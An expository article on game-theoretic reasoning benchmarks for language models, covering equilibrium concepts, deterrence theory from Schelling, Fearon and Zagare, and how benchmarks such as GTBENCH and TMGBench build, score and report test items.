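# Game-theoretic reasoning benchmarks for language models

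## The game theory the benchmarks rest on

A game-theoretic reasoning benchmark is a test that gives a language model a game with stated payoffs and scores the model's answer or play. A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text one word or piece of a word at a time. The game may be a table with four outcomes, many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a sealed-bid auction or a hand of poker. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which what each party gets depends on what the others do. It suits testing because it often supplies a right answer, or at least a way to measure how far off an answer is. Scholars were applying it to war and politics by the 1950s (Turocy and von Stengel, *Game Theory*, 2003).

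A player is anyone who makes decisions in the game, and a payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome, whatever the reason. The units are arbitrary, so doubling all of one player's payoffs, or adding ten to each, doesn't change what that player should do. The standard analysis assumes that players are rational, meaning each picks whatever brings the highest payoff given what they expect the others to do.

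### Two small tables

The simplest kind of game is a matrix game, in which the players choose once, at the same time, and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of choices. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
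| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these numbers in a computer tournament he began organising in 1979, and *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies* lists them as still the most common in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives the usual names: 5 is the temptation, 3 the reward, 1 the punishment and 0 the sucker's payoff. Any four numbers that keep this order from highest to lowest create the same dilemma.

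If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives Row more either way, so it is a dominant strategy, and the same holds for Column. Two rational players therefore get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

Most games have no dominant strategy, so analyzing them requires a weaker concept. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, which shows that an equilibrium can leave all players worse off than they would be under another outcome.

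Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. Whoever swerves loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash.

| | Column yields | Column holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Row holds** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here the best response to a player who yields is to hold (5 against 3), and the best response to a player who holds is to yield (1 against 0). So there are two equilibria, one in which Row yields and one in which Column does. Each player prefers the one in which the other yields, and the table doesn't determine which they will reach. An examiner who marked "hold" as correct and "yield" as a mistake would therefore be grading a guess about what the other driver will do.

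So far each player has used a pure strategy, which always picks one action. A mixed strategy picks among actions with stated probabilities. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium once players may mix, and Chicken has a third equilibrium of this kind. To find it, look for the point at which a player has no reason to favour either action, since a player who did favour one would simply take it. Suppose Column yields with probability *p*. Then Row expects

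- from yielding: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- from holding: 5*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 5*p*

Row's expected payoffs from yielding and holding are equal when *p* = 1/3. The table is symmetric, so Row must also yield with probability 1/3 to keep Column indifferent. Each side then holds with probability 2/3, so they collide with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Each has an expected payoff of 5/3, well below the 3 they would each get if both yielded.

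Row's payoffs determine Column's probability, a point that people and, as later sections show, models get wrong. If the crash becomes worse for Row alone, with a payoff of −10 instead of 0, Column must yield with probability 11/13, while Row still yields with probability 1/3. Turocy and von Stengel call this the least intuitive aspect of mixed equilibrium. In their example, a software vendor decides whether to inspect a customer who may be cheating on a licence. A heavier penalty for cheating lowers the equilibrium rate of inspection but leaves the rate of cheating unchanged.

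Both tables are general-sum games, in which the players can gain together or lose together. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. The difference matters for scoring because an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees its user a minimum average payoff whatever the opponent does, which makes equilibrium play a safe standard. Equilibrium play in Chicken has no such guarantee. A player who yields one time in three against someone who always holds averages 1/3, not 5/3. In general-sum games, the best move depends on the other player.

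### Turns, private information and repetition

In a sequential game the players move in turn, and later moves can depend on earlier ones. If Row moves first in Chicken and Column sees the move, the game becomes a tree with three decision points, or nodes: Row's opening choice, Column's reply if Row yielded, and Column's reply if Row held. Backward induction solves the game by working from the last moves back to the first.

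1. If Row yielded, Column gets 3 by yielding and 5 by holding, so Column holds.
2. If Row held, Column gets 1 by yielding and 0 by holding, so Column yields.
3. Row can foresee both replies. Yielding therefore brings Row 1 and holding brings 5, so Row holds.

The outcome is 5 for Row and 1 for Column. Moving first can also benefit both players. Turocy and von Stengel describe an internet provider who chooses between good and bad service while a customer decides whether to buy. When both choose at once, bad service is the provider's dominant strategy, so the customer doesn't buy and each gets 1. When the provider commits first and the customer can see the quality, the provider chooses good service, the customer buys, and each gets 2.

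A strategy in a sequential game is a complete plan that specifies a move at every node, including nodes that play never reaches. Column could adopt the plan "hold whatever Row does". If Row believes it, Row's best response is to yield, and Column collects 5. Neither gains by switching alone, so this too is a Nash equilibrium, but backward induction rules it out because it depends on a threat that Column would regret carrying out. The central issue in deterrence is whether a player would really carry out a threat, and the plain definition of Nash equilibrium does not separate threats that would be carried out from those that would not.

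Backward induction also fails once a player has private information, something one player knows and the other does not, such as a card, a valuation or a willingness to fight. In another example from the same survey, a startup faces a large company that is equally likely to have a strong rival product in development or nothing much. The startup should sell out to a strong company and fight a weak one, but it sees only whether the company announces a product. If weak companies never announced, the startup would sell after every announcement, so a weak company would profit by announcing. If weak companies always announced, the startup would fight. In equilibrium the weak company bluffs half the time and the startup fights three times in four. As in poker, the payoffs always add up to the same total.

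Repetition also changes a game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. A player who defects gains 2 in the current round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If another round follows with probability *d*, cooperation gives at least as high an expected payoff when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. This reasoning fails if both players know in advance which round is the last. Defection is dominant in that round, so nothing done in the round before can affect it, and the same logic applies to each earlier round back to the first. Anyone who writes a test with this game therefore has to decide whether to tell the model how many rounds remain.

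### What a test item looks like

An item has four parts: a prompt, a required answer format, a parser that reads the answer, and a score. The template in Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, is a clear model for the first two. An item along the same lines, with the payoffs of Chicken filled in, could read:

> You and another person will each pick a letter at the same time. You pick J or F. They pick K or Q.
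> J and K: you earn $3, they earn $3.
> J and Q: you earn $1, they earn $5.
> F and K: you earn $5, they earn $1.
> F and Q: neither of you earns anything.
> Work through the decision, then finish with "Therefore, I choose X", where X is J or F.

The actions are labeled with neutral letters because a word like "swerve" would let the model recognize which famous game this is. The closing sentence is fixed so that the parser, a small program, can find it and record the letter. Foster's prompt lists what each player earns but doesn't tell the model to maximize its own earnings, so a model that favors a fair split has not broken any instruction.

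*Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) prints a full test item for Kuhn poker, a miniature game with a three-card deck. In the prompt, the model holds the Jack, the betting so far is one check, the pot is two chips, and the model may check (0) or bet (1). The model must give its reasoning before its action, in two labelled fields that a program can read. This order is meant to stop it from picking a move and inventing reasons afterwards. The printed example mistakenly gives conflicting instructions: one line requires a reply of only 0 or 1, and a few lines later another requires a reply only in the two-field format.

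Testers have to decide how to handle a reply that contains no legal move. In *GTBENCH*, a suite of ten games, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted only matches in which every move was legal, and separately reported how many attempts that took. Most models of that period completed nearly all their matches. CodeLlama-34b-Instruct, when told to reason first, completed only 58% of its games of Breakthrough, a simplified relative of chess, so its score in Breakthrough covers only those games.

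The score can simply be the share of moves that agree with the solution. For matches, Duan and colleagues subtract the opponent's total points from the model's and divide by the sum of the two, which gives a number between −1 and 1. With one point for a win and half for a draw, a model that wins 30 matches of 50, draws 10 and loses 10 has 35 points to 15, and scores 0.4. This works for zero-sum games, but they also apply the formula to general-sum games, with payoffs in place of wins. There it misses the most important difference, because two players who cooperate throughout the prisoner's dilemma get the same score, 0, as two who defect throughout.

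Chain-of-thought prompting means instructing a model to write out its steps before it answers. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, whether or not it is instructed to. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random the output is. At zero, the model always produces the most likely next piece of text, and higher values give less likely pieces a better chance.

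### Solving, choosing and playing

Testers can set a model three different tasks with the same payoff table, and mixing them up causes much confusion about scores. The first is to solve the game, for instance by stating the equilibrium probabilities. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses this task and grades the strategies by exploitability, which is how much the players could gain in total by switching to best responses. The second is to choose a move, as in the Chicken item above. The third is to play against someone, for one round or many.

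A model can work out an equilibrium correctly and still not follow it when choosing an action. Foster gave six current models a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to mismatch, so the only equilibrium is mixed. He then read a random sample of the written reasoning. In all 48 sampled replies from Gemma 4, from Qwen3.8 and from Claude Haiku 5.5 in the column role, the model worked out the equilibrium mix correctly and then argued for one particular action, in one case explaining that it had to pick one.

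That is hard to fault in a single round, because at a mixed equilibrium every action in the mix has the same expected payoff, so any of them is a best response. Over many replies, however, an opponent can learn to predict a model that leans the same way each time. To test whether a model mixes, a tester has to give it the same item many times and compare the frequencies of its choices with the equilibrium probabilities. Raising the temperature doesn't fix the problem, since Foster found that it pushed choices towards equal probabilities whether or not those were the equilibrium ones.

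A model's choice of move is weak evidence of whether it solved the game. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on three models that always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when the prompt named it. In freshly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, the same models cooperated between 0 and 39% of the time. Their cooperation in the named game seems to be a habit tied to a familiar story. A benchmark item that records only the move can't separate capability, which is what a model can work out, from disposition, which is what it tends to choose.

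Duan and colleagues found that the models of 2024 almost always lost to a simple search program at games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, where nothing is hidden and chance plays no part. Such a win rate depends on the opponent as well as the model. One remedy is to use the exact equilibrium as the opponent, as in *GENSTRAT* (2026), where ten models played 27 games that the researchers had solved. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, picked an action with zero regret (one that gives up nothing compared with the best available) 99% of the time. However, it did not randomise as the equilibrium does. Counting zero-regret moves cannot detect this, because every action in an equilibrium mix has zero regret against the equilibrium.

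## Stating what deterrence asks of a reasoner

Deterrence is the attempt to stop someone from acting by making them expect to lose by it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called it "the exploitation of potential force", as opposed to the use of force. A model's score on a game is evidence about deterrence only if the game required the reasoning that deterrence requires. The work of Schelling and of the political scientists James Fearon, Robert Powell, Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour points to five demands on a reasoner:

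1. judging whether an opponent would carry out a threat
2. inferring resolve, meaning willingness to fight, from costly signals
3. seeing what commitment does
4. looking ahead through several moves
5. revising beliefs about the opponent as evidence arrives

None of these writers made such a list, and another reader of their work might divide it differently. One small game involves nearly everything on the list.

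### A challenger and two kinds of defender

A challenger wants something that a defender holds, say a disputed island. The challenger moves first and either does nothing or challenges. If it challenges, the defender either concedes or fights. The defender may be weak or resolute, and the two types differ only in how they value a fight.

| Outcome | Challenger | Weak defender | Resolute defender |
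|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger does nothing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defender concedes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defender fights | −5 | −2 | 1 |

Both types of defender want the challenger to believe they will fight, but only the resolute one would, since it gets 1 from fighting and 0 from conceding. The weak one would get −2 from fighting instead of 0. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare distinguishes between credible and capable threats. A threat is credible if carrying it out is rational, and capable if the threatened player prefers the status quo to the outcome if the threat is carried out. Both defenders' threats are capable, because the challenger gets −5 from a fight and 0 from the status quo, but only the resolute defender's threat is credible.

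Schelling used the words differently. He defined a threat as a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. A resolute defender who says "we will fight" is giving what Schelling called a warning, which only has to be believable as information. A weak defender who says the same thing is making a threat, which needs more than words to be credible.

The weak defender's plan to fight can still be part of a Nash equilibrium, like the plan in Chicken to hold whatever happens. The game theorist Reinhard Selten's perfectness criterion rules out such plans by requiring a rational choice at every decision point. Zagare and Kilgour built their theory on that criterion. In *Double deterrence*, Zagare (2023) argues that the classical Cold War theorists, including Schelling, assumed players who are rational when an opponent deters them and irrational when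 they do the deterring. This criticism fits Schelling's remark that looking fully rational doesn't always help. It fits his account of commitment much less well, because there the defender changes its own payoffs so that fighting becomes rational.

If the challenger knows which defender it faces, it challenges the weak one, which concedes, and leaves the resolute one alone, so there is never a fight. If only the defender knows its type, and the challenger thinks it is resolute with probability *r*, the challenger's average payoff from challenging is 3(1 − *r*) − 5*r* = 3 − 8*r*. This beats doing nothing only if *r* is below 3/8.

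At *r* = 1/4 the challenger should go ahead because its expected gain is 1, even though one time in four it will end up in a war that costs it 5. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes the same trade-off in a game where one state seizes territory and the other must accept the loss or fight. Seizing more brings the first state a larger gain if the other accepts, but makes war more likely. Under broad conditions, the best amount to seize carries some chance of war. A fair tester would therefore grade a model on whether it challenged when *r* was below 3/8 and held back when *r* was above, since whether a particular challenge ends in war is a matter of luck.

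### What commitment changes

Suppose the defender has publicly sworn never to give up the island, so that conceding would now lower its payoff by 3 more, through lost office or reputation. The weak defender gets −3 by conceding and −2 by fighting, so it fights. The challenger can foresee this and does nothing. Making one of its own options worse has therefore let the defender keep its 4.

In Schelling's everyday example, a man wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He signs a binding contract to forfeit $5,000 to a third party if he pays more than $16,000, and shows it to the seller. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth, so the seller can take $16,000 or find another buyer. This works only if the seller sees the contract and the third party isn't around to cancel it.

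The size of the penalty matters, as Schelling showed by subtracting a penalty from one row of a payoff table. In the island game, the penalty for conceding has to exceed 2. With a penalty of 1, the weak defender gets −1 by conceding and −2 by fighting, so it still concedes, and the oath only lowers its payoff. A tester can therefore compare a model's answers for penalties of 1 and 3. A model that has learned only that commitment deters will give the same answer for both.

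Few governments can credibly commit themselves to a certain catastrophe, and Schelling's answer was the threat that leaves something to chance. The defender commits itself to a response that might get out of hand, such as moving troops into contact. Suppose this response leads to war with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves the challenger with its prize. The challenger then expects 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2, so it stays out. The weak defender expects −0.8 from carrying out the response, so a penalty for backing down of just over 0.8 is enough to make it follow through, whereas a threat of certain war needed a penalty above 2. Schelling called the deliberate creation of such a risk brinkmanship. He insisted that the risk must lie partly outside the threatener's control, because a government that says it may or may not retaliate, as it sees fit, shows its opponent that it can still back down.

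Later models tie the size of the risk to military strength. In Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), using more force also raises the danger of escalation, and a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. *Threading the Needle* (2025) builds on this trade-off to examine when limited conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed state.

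Scholars disagree about whether any of this is good advice for governments. Zagare cites studies of past crises that found no support for Schelling's bargaining tactics, and recommends conditional cooperation instead, though he is defending his own theory against a rival. Test items can avoid this dispute by stating the payoffs, including the penalty, as numbers, because both sides would then solve them the same way. A general question about whether a leader should give up the option of retreat has no answer that both sides would accept.

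### Signals and what they teach

The challenger would learn nothing by asking the defender whether it would fight, because both types prefer 4 to whatever follows a challenge and would therefore say yes. Fearon proves a version of this for his own game: if an announcement has no direct effect on payoffs, the first state makes the same demand whatever the second one announces, leaving aside equilibria in which it picks demands at random. He cites July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning made little difference in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

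Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues instead that costless threats can carry information. A threat changes how other states see the one that makes it, which can be dangerous, and only a sufficiently resolved state will accept that danger. The two results don't conflict, because they rest on different assumptions. In the island game, nothing happens after the last row of the table, so the announcement has no later consequences. An item writer who wants "ignore the announcement" to be the right answer has to rule out later consequences in the same way.

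According to Fearon, the challenger learns something from a signal only if a less resolute state might not wish to send it. It isn't enough for the signal to be burdensome. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes tying hands, where a leader suffers a penalty later and only for backing down, from sinking costs, where a leader bears the burden at once, for instance by mobilising troops. The oath about the island ties hands. More and less resolute leaders can both swear it and would both then fight, so it deters the challenger without revealing which type of leader swore it.

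Now suppose the defender can sink a cost *c* instead, and the challenger stays away from any defender that pays it. Paying gives either type 4 − *c*. Not paying leads to a challenge, which leaves the weak type with 0 and the resolute type with 1. The weak defender will therefore pay up to 4, and the resolute one only up to 3. Since the weak type would pay any cost the resolute type would, a model that treats the spending as proof of resolve is wrong.

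A signal that risks war does better. Suppose mobilisation sets off a war with probability *k*, whatever the challenger does, and otherwise persuades the challenger to stay out. The weak defender expects 4(1 − *k*) − 2*k* = 4 − 6*k* from mobilising, which is less than the 0 it gets by staying quiet once *k* exceeds 2/3. The resolute defender expects 4(1 − *k*) + *k* = 4 − 3*k*, which is more than the 1 it gets by staying quiet for any *k* below 1. A mobilisation with a 70% chance of war would therefore separate the types, because only the resolute defender would choose it. This illustrates Fearon's conclusion that a rational state may run a real risk of war to show that it would fight.

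Most signals fall between proof and noise, and then the challenger has to revise its belief by the right amount. Say it starts at *r* = 1/4 and sees the defender send ships. Resolute defenders always do this and weak ones do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, the chance of resolve is now

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

which is above 3/8, so the challenger should call off a challenge that was right a moment earlier. If weak defenders send ships 60% of the time, the chance is only about 0.36 and it should go ahead. Two items that differ in this one number will show whether a model does the arithmetic or just reacts to ships.

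### Several moves ahead

The island game ends after two moves, which is too short to show how a later choice can undo an earlier one. In Zagare's longer version, the challenger first decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the defender concedes or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger backs down or holds firm. Zagare needs only the order in which each player prefers the outcomes, ranked from 4 for best to 1 for worst.

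| Outcome | Defender | Challenger who would back down | Challenger who would hold firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Defender concedes | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Challenger backs down | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Conflict | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two cases differ only in the order of the challenger's two lowest-ranked outcomes. In both, the defender would rather concede than fight, so its threat is not credible by Zagare's definition. Deterrence still succeeds against the first challenger. Because that challenger would back down at the last move, the defender can safely resist, and the demand isn't worth making. The second challenger would hold firm, so the defender concedes and the challenger gains by making the demand.

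A model that considers only whether the defender would really fight will predict that deterrence will fail in both cases, and will be wrong about the first. Zagare says classical theorists made a similar error by focusing on the defender's threat and neglecting the challenger's.

When players are unsure of each other, they have to both look ahead and revise their beliefs. In another of Zagare's models, a challenger starts a crisis expecting the defender to give in, and is surprised when the defender responds. If the challenger infers that the defender would also match a further escalation, it stops, and the conflict stays limited. If it infers that one more push will make the defender surrender, it escalates, and an all-out war follows when that belief is wrong. Zagare reads the Cuban missile crisis as the first pattern and the First World War as the second.

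In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Powell (1988) solved a game in which each state is uncertain of the other's resolve, and found that the more resolute state may not prevail and that greater resolve can even lower a state's chances. Because these results are counterintuitive, examiners have to solve a game of this kind to write its answer key, rather than rely on intuition.

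### Which games test which demand

Most of the games available to testers fall into four families. In the table, "auctions" means a single round of sealed bids.

| Demand | Matrix games | Repeated games | Auctions | Sequential games with private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the opponent carry out the threat? | No | Partly | No | Yes, if general-sum |
| Inferring resolve from costly signals | No | No | Partly | Yes |
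| Seeing what commitment does | Partly | Partly | No | Only with a committing move |
| Looking ahead | No | Yes, with a known last round | No | Yes |
| Revising beliefs | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Matrix games leave out the order of moves, so a two-by-two table of the game against the weak defender doesn't show that the defender's threat is empty. A matrix can still test the effect of a commitment. If a tester changes the defender's payoff for conceding from 0 to −3, the game no longer has an equilibrium that includes a challenge. Testers can build the same before-and-after pair for Chicken.

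In repeated games, a player can punish a defection in later rounds, and the other has to judge whether it will. Each round also gives the model evidence about how its opponent plays. The usual versions leave out hidden resolve, since both players see the same payoff table. The model therefore learns the opponent's habits rather than how much the opponent would sacrifice to win.

Auctions, like deterrence, involve private stakes. In an all-pay auction, bidders pay whether they win or lose, much as a state bears the cost of mobilising whatever the outcome. But when bids are sealed, bidders act without seeing each other's signals, and none of them has a threat to carry out.

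The remaining category, sequential games with private information, can test the most demands, but testers usually use poker. Poker has bluffing, hidden cards and several rounds of betting. With two players, though, it is zero-sum, so it can't contain a deterrent threat in Schelling's sense, which is a threat to do something that would harm both sides. Schelling considered pure conflict a special case that would hardly ever arise outside a war of extermination. A high poker score is therefore good evidence about how well a model revises its beliefs, but no evidence about whether it can tell a credible threat from an empty one. To test all five demands together, a benchmark builder needs a general-sum game with hidden types, at least three moves and an optional commitment, which means extending something like the island game.

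### When nobody knows the payoffs

A critic can object that real leaders never see a payoff table. They don't know how much their opponent would lose in a war, and may not know how much they would lose themselves. The theorists largely admit this. Schelling warned that assuming rational calculation could produce either a good approximation of behaviour or a caricature. He also doubted that a government acts as one player in a crisis, since the decision may depend on who is in the room. Zagare calls measuring players' utilities perhaps the most daunting precondition for testing any theory of rational choice.

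Modellers reply that a game can include a player's ignorance of the other side's payoffs. In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, Powell (1987) observed that scholars recognised incomplete information as essential to crises but generally left it out of their models, and he built one that included it. The lecture notes *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* likewise move from an escalation game in which resolve is known to one in which it isn't. In the island game, too, the challenger doesn't know the defender's payoffs. It only needs to know which types of defender are possible and whether the probability of facing the resolute type is above or below 3/8.

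This answers the objection only in part, because someone must still supply the list of types and the starting probability. The 3/8 threshold also depends on how much the challenger would lose in a war. If that loss were 9 instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 1/4. Fearon, following John Harsanyi, notes that two fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, and that leaders who differ because the world is too complex for them fall outside the strict theory. He finds it entirely plausible that real leaders differ in this way.

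A benchmark that states the payoffs can test whether a model reasons correctly from the stakes, but not whether it can judge what the stakes are. Simulated nuclear crises require that judgement because the model reads a scenario instead of a payoff table, but the tester then has no exact answer to score against.

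## Testing whether a model finds the equilibrium of a two-by-two game

When an item states the payoffs, the simplest question is which outcomes are equilibria. The smallest games worth asking about have two players with two actions each. Many early studies used only a few famous ones, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and a model may do well on those only because it has read about them. A tester can instead cover all two-by-two games, because there are only 144 once the payoffs are reduced to rankings.

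### The 144 games

In a strictly ordinal two-by-two game, each player ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), without ties. Each player has 24 possible rankings, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 tables. Renaming a player's two actions changes the table but not the game, so each game appears four times, leaving 144 distinct games (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026, *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*). Twelve of these are symmetric. The other 132 form 66 pairs that differ only in who is Row and who is Column, so a tester who ignores the roles has 78 games, as *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) explains. Keeping all 144 lets the tester check whether a model gives matching answers when the players swap roles, as it should.

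Each player's ranking of the payoffs is enough to find the pure equilibria, since whether a player gains by switching depends only on which of two payoffs is larger. Mixed equilibria also depend on how far apart the payoffs are, which is why making the crash worse in Chicken changed Column's probability even though the order of each player's payoffs stayed the same.

A game has exactly one pure equilibrium if at least one player has a dominant strategy, meaning that the player's best response is the same whatever the opponent does. This is true for half of the 24 rankings, so both players have a dominant strategy in 36 of the 144 games, exactly one does in 72, and neither does in 36. That gives 108 games with one pure equilibrium. Of the remaining 36, half have two, as in Chicken, and half have none, because at every outcome one of the players wants to switch.

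In a 2005 book, Goforth and Robinson arranged the 144 games in a 12 × 12 grid, known as the Robinson-Goforth topology and often called a periodic table of games. Neighbouring games differ by a swap of two adjacent ranks, such as a player's worst and second-worst outcomes. With the payoffs printed earlier, exchanging the 0 and the 1 for both players turns the prisoner's dilemma into Chicken. Bruns (2015) uses the symmetric games as coordinates, so any game combines Row's payoffs from one symmetric game with Column's from another.

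Swaps matter for deterrence. The oath in the island game worked because it swapped the weak defender's two lowest outcomes, and a penalty of 1 failed because it did not change their order. A swap can also represent a mistake about the opponent, as in *Game theory analysis when playing the wrong game* (2023), which uses payoff tables for Jimmy Carter and Ayatollah Khomeini as its example. Two neighbouring games with different equilibria make a good pair of test items, because a model that recognises the general type of game without reading the payoffs will get one of them wrong.

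### How TMGBench asks and scores

In *TMGBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) turned all 144 games into test items. A plain item contains the payoff table and a note that larger numbers mean higher payoffs and that both players want to maximise their own. The model has the role of a spectator and must give a list of outcomes, which may be empty. Because it is solving the game rather than choosing a move, a preference for cooperation shouldn't affect its answer. Wang and colleagues ran each item four times at a temperature of 0 or near 0.

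If the prompt gives the ranks as numbers, the model may treat them as amounts. To avoid this, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which tests GPT-5 and three other models in a repeated conflict game, describes only the order of the outcomes, on the grounds that numbers may encourage arithmetic around one particular set of payoffs.

The perfect accuracy rate (PAR) counts only answers that match the key exactly. If *c*(*g*) is the number of exact answers to game *g* in *T* tests, then

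PAR = (1/144) × Σ *c*(*g*)/*T*, summed over the 144 games.

The answer key for Chicken lists two outcomes. If a model lists both in two of four tests and only one in the other two, Chicken contributes 2/4 = 0.5.

The inconsistency degree (ID) gives partial credit. Let *f*(*g*, *o*) be the share of tests in which the model lists outcome *o*, and let *k*(*g*, *o*) be 1 if the key lists it and 0 if not. Then

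ID = (1/144) × Σ (1/4) × Σ [*f*(*g*, *o*) − *k*(*g*, *o*)]²,

where the inner sum runs over the four outcomes. Lower is better. In the same example the model lists one equilibrium every time and the other half the time, so Chicken contributes (1/4) × 0.5² = 0.0625.

The bias degree (BD) ignores the key and compares each game with its "sister", the same game with the seats exchanged:

BD = (1/144) × Σ (1/4) × Σ [*f*(*g*, *o*) − *f*(*g*′, *o*′)]²,

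where *g*′ is the sister game and *o*′ is the outcome that corresponds to *o*. Zero means that changing seats made no difference. Wang and colleagues print a pair of replies from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, that shows what a high value looks like. One of the games was this:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 3, 1 | 1, 4 |
| **A2** | 2, 3 | 4, 2 |

The model worked out every best response correctly and then listed (A1, B2) and (A2, B1) as equilibria. Neither is an equilibrium, because Player A would switch in both cases. In the sister game, it listed the outcomes that correspond to (A1, B1) and (A2, B2), the two it had left out of the first game. If it did this in every test, all four differences would be 1 and the game would contribute 1, the maximum.

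Both lists contain exactly the outcomes where Player B is best responding, so the model seems to have checked B's incentives but not A's. Wang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in OpenAI's GPT models across the games with no pure equilibrium, and thought it strange. Reversing the order of the players in the prompt didn't remove it. The asymmetry could be explained if the models tend to report one player's best responses, but two printed replies aren't enough to prove that they do.

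Reimplementations of the bias degree should follow this example rather than the paper's printed formula. The formula pairs the game in row *i*, column *j* of the grid with the one in row *j*, column *i*. The example reflects the grid in the other diagonal, pairing row 3, column 4 with row 9, column 10, and those two tables are the same game with the players swapped.

The scores also need a baseline. A program that always returned an empty list would have a perfect bias degree of 0. Its inconsistency degree would be 25%, slightly better than the 27.15% GPT-4o-mini got when it had to answer without writing out any steps. Its perfect accuracy rate would be 12.5%, from the 18 games where an empty list is correct. A low bias degree is therefore weak evidence that a model can find equilibria unless its accuracy is also high.

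### Scores by model and prompt

Wang and colleagues tried a direct prompt for the answer alone and a chain-of-thought prompt. The table shows results on the plain items as percentages. The last three models are reasoning models.

| Model | PAR, direct | PAR, chain of thought | ID, chain of thought | BD, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.02 | 54.29 | 15.32 | 26.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.93 | 74.02 | 4.38 | 8.29 |
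| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.38 | 79.69 | 7.13 | 14.34 |
| GPT-4o | 52.08 | 80.38 | 3.78 | 7.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.83 | 86.11 | 3.31 | 6.55 |
| o3-mini | 93.40 | 93.23 | 2.17 | 4.34 |
| deepseek-reasoner | 98.78 | 97.74 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.13 | 98.78 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

Writing out the steps raised GPT-4o's score from 52% to 80% and Gemma 3's from 21% to 86%. It did not help the reasoning models, which write out their steps anyway. The low scores on direct answers are therefore better evidence of how little most of these models could do without working space than of what they could do with it.

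### Where the errors are

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have almost the same accuracy with chain of thought, but they fail on different games.

| Model | No pure equilibrium (18 games) | One (108 games) | Two (18 games) | All 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.72 | 92.36 | 54.17 | 80.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.11 | 88.89 | 18.06 | 79.69 |

The headline score is an average weighted by the number of games in each group. For GPT-4o it is (18 × 34.72 + 108 × 92.36 + 18 × 54.17)/144 = 80.38. Three quarters of the games have one pure equilibrium, so a model that solved all of those and no others would score 75%.

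Those games are easy because at least one player has a dominant strategy. The solver finds it, assumes that player will use it, and looks up the other player's best response. If neither player has a dominant strategy, the solver must check the outcomes from both players' perspectives without stopping at the first that looks stable. Anyone using the benchmark should ask for the three class scores and check them against the overall score. For GPT-4o-mini, the printed class scores average 66.3%, while the overall results list 74.02%.

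The class scores for the harder games are based on little data. At a temperature near 0, four runs of the same item are nearly identical, so each of these scores depends on 18 tables rather than 72 separate attempts.

A prompt can also reduce errors in one class of games and increase them in another. Wang and colleagues told the models to work out the choice from A's perspective, then from B's. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 72% to nearly 100% on games with one pure equilibrium, but fell from 71% to 47% on games with two. Presumably the instruction leads the model to settle on one choice per player, which yields only one outcome. No model improved in all three classes.

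The answer key can be criticized for games with no pure equilibrium. It expects an empty list, but these games still have a mixed equilibrium. If the ranks in the table above count as payoffs, A plays A1 with probability 1/4 and B plays B1 with probability 3/4 in that equilibrium. The outcome (A2, B1) occurs with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and (A1, B2) with probability only 1/16.

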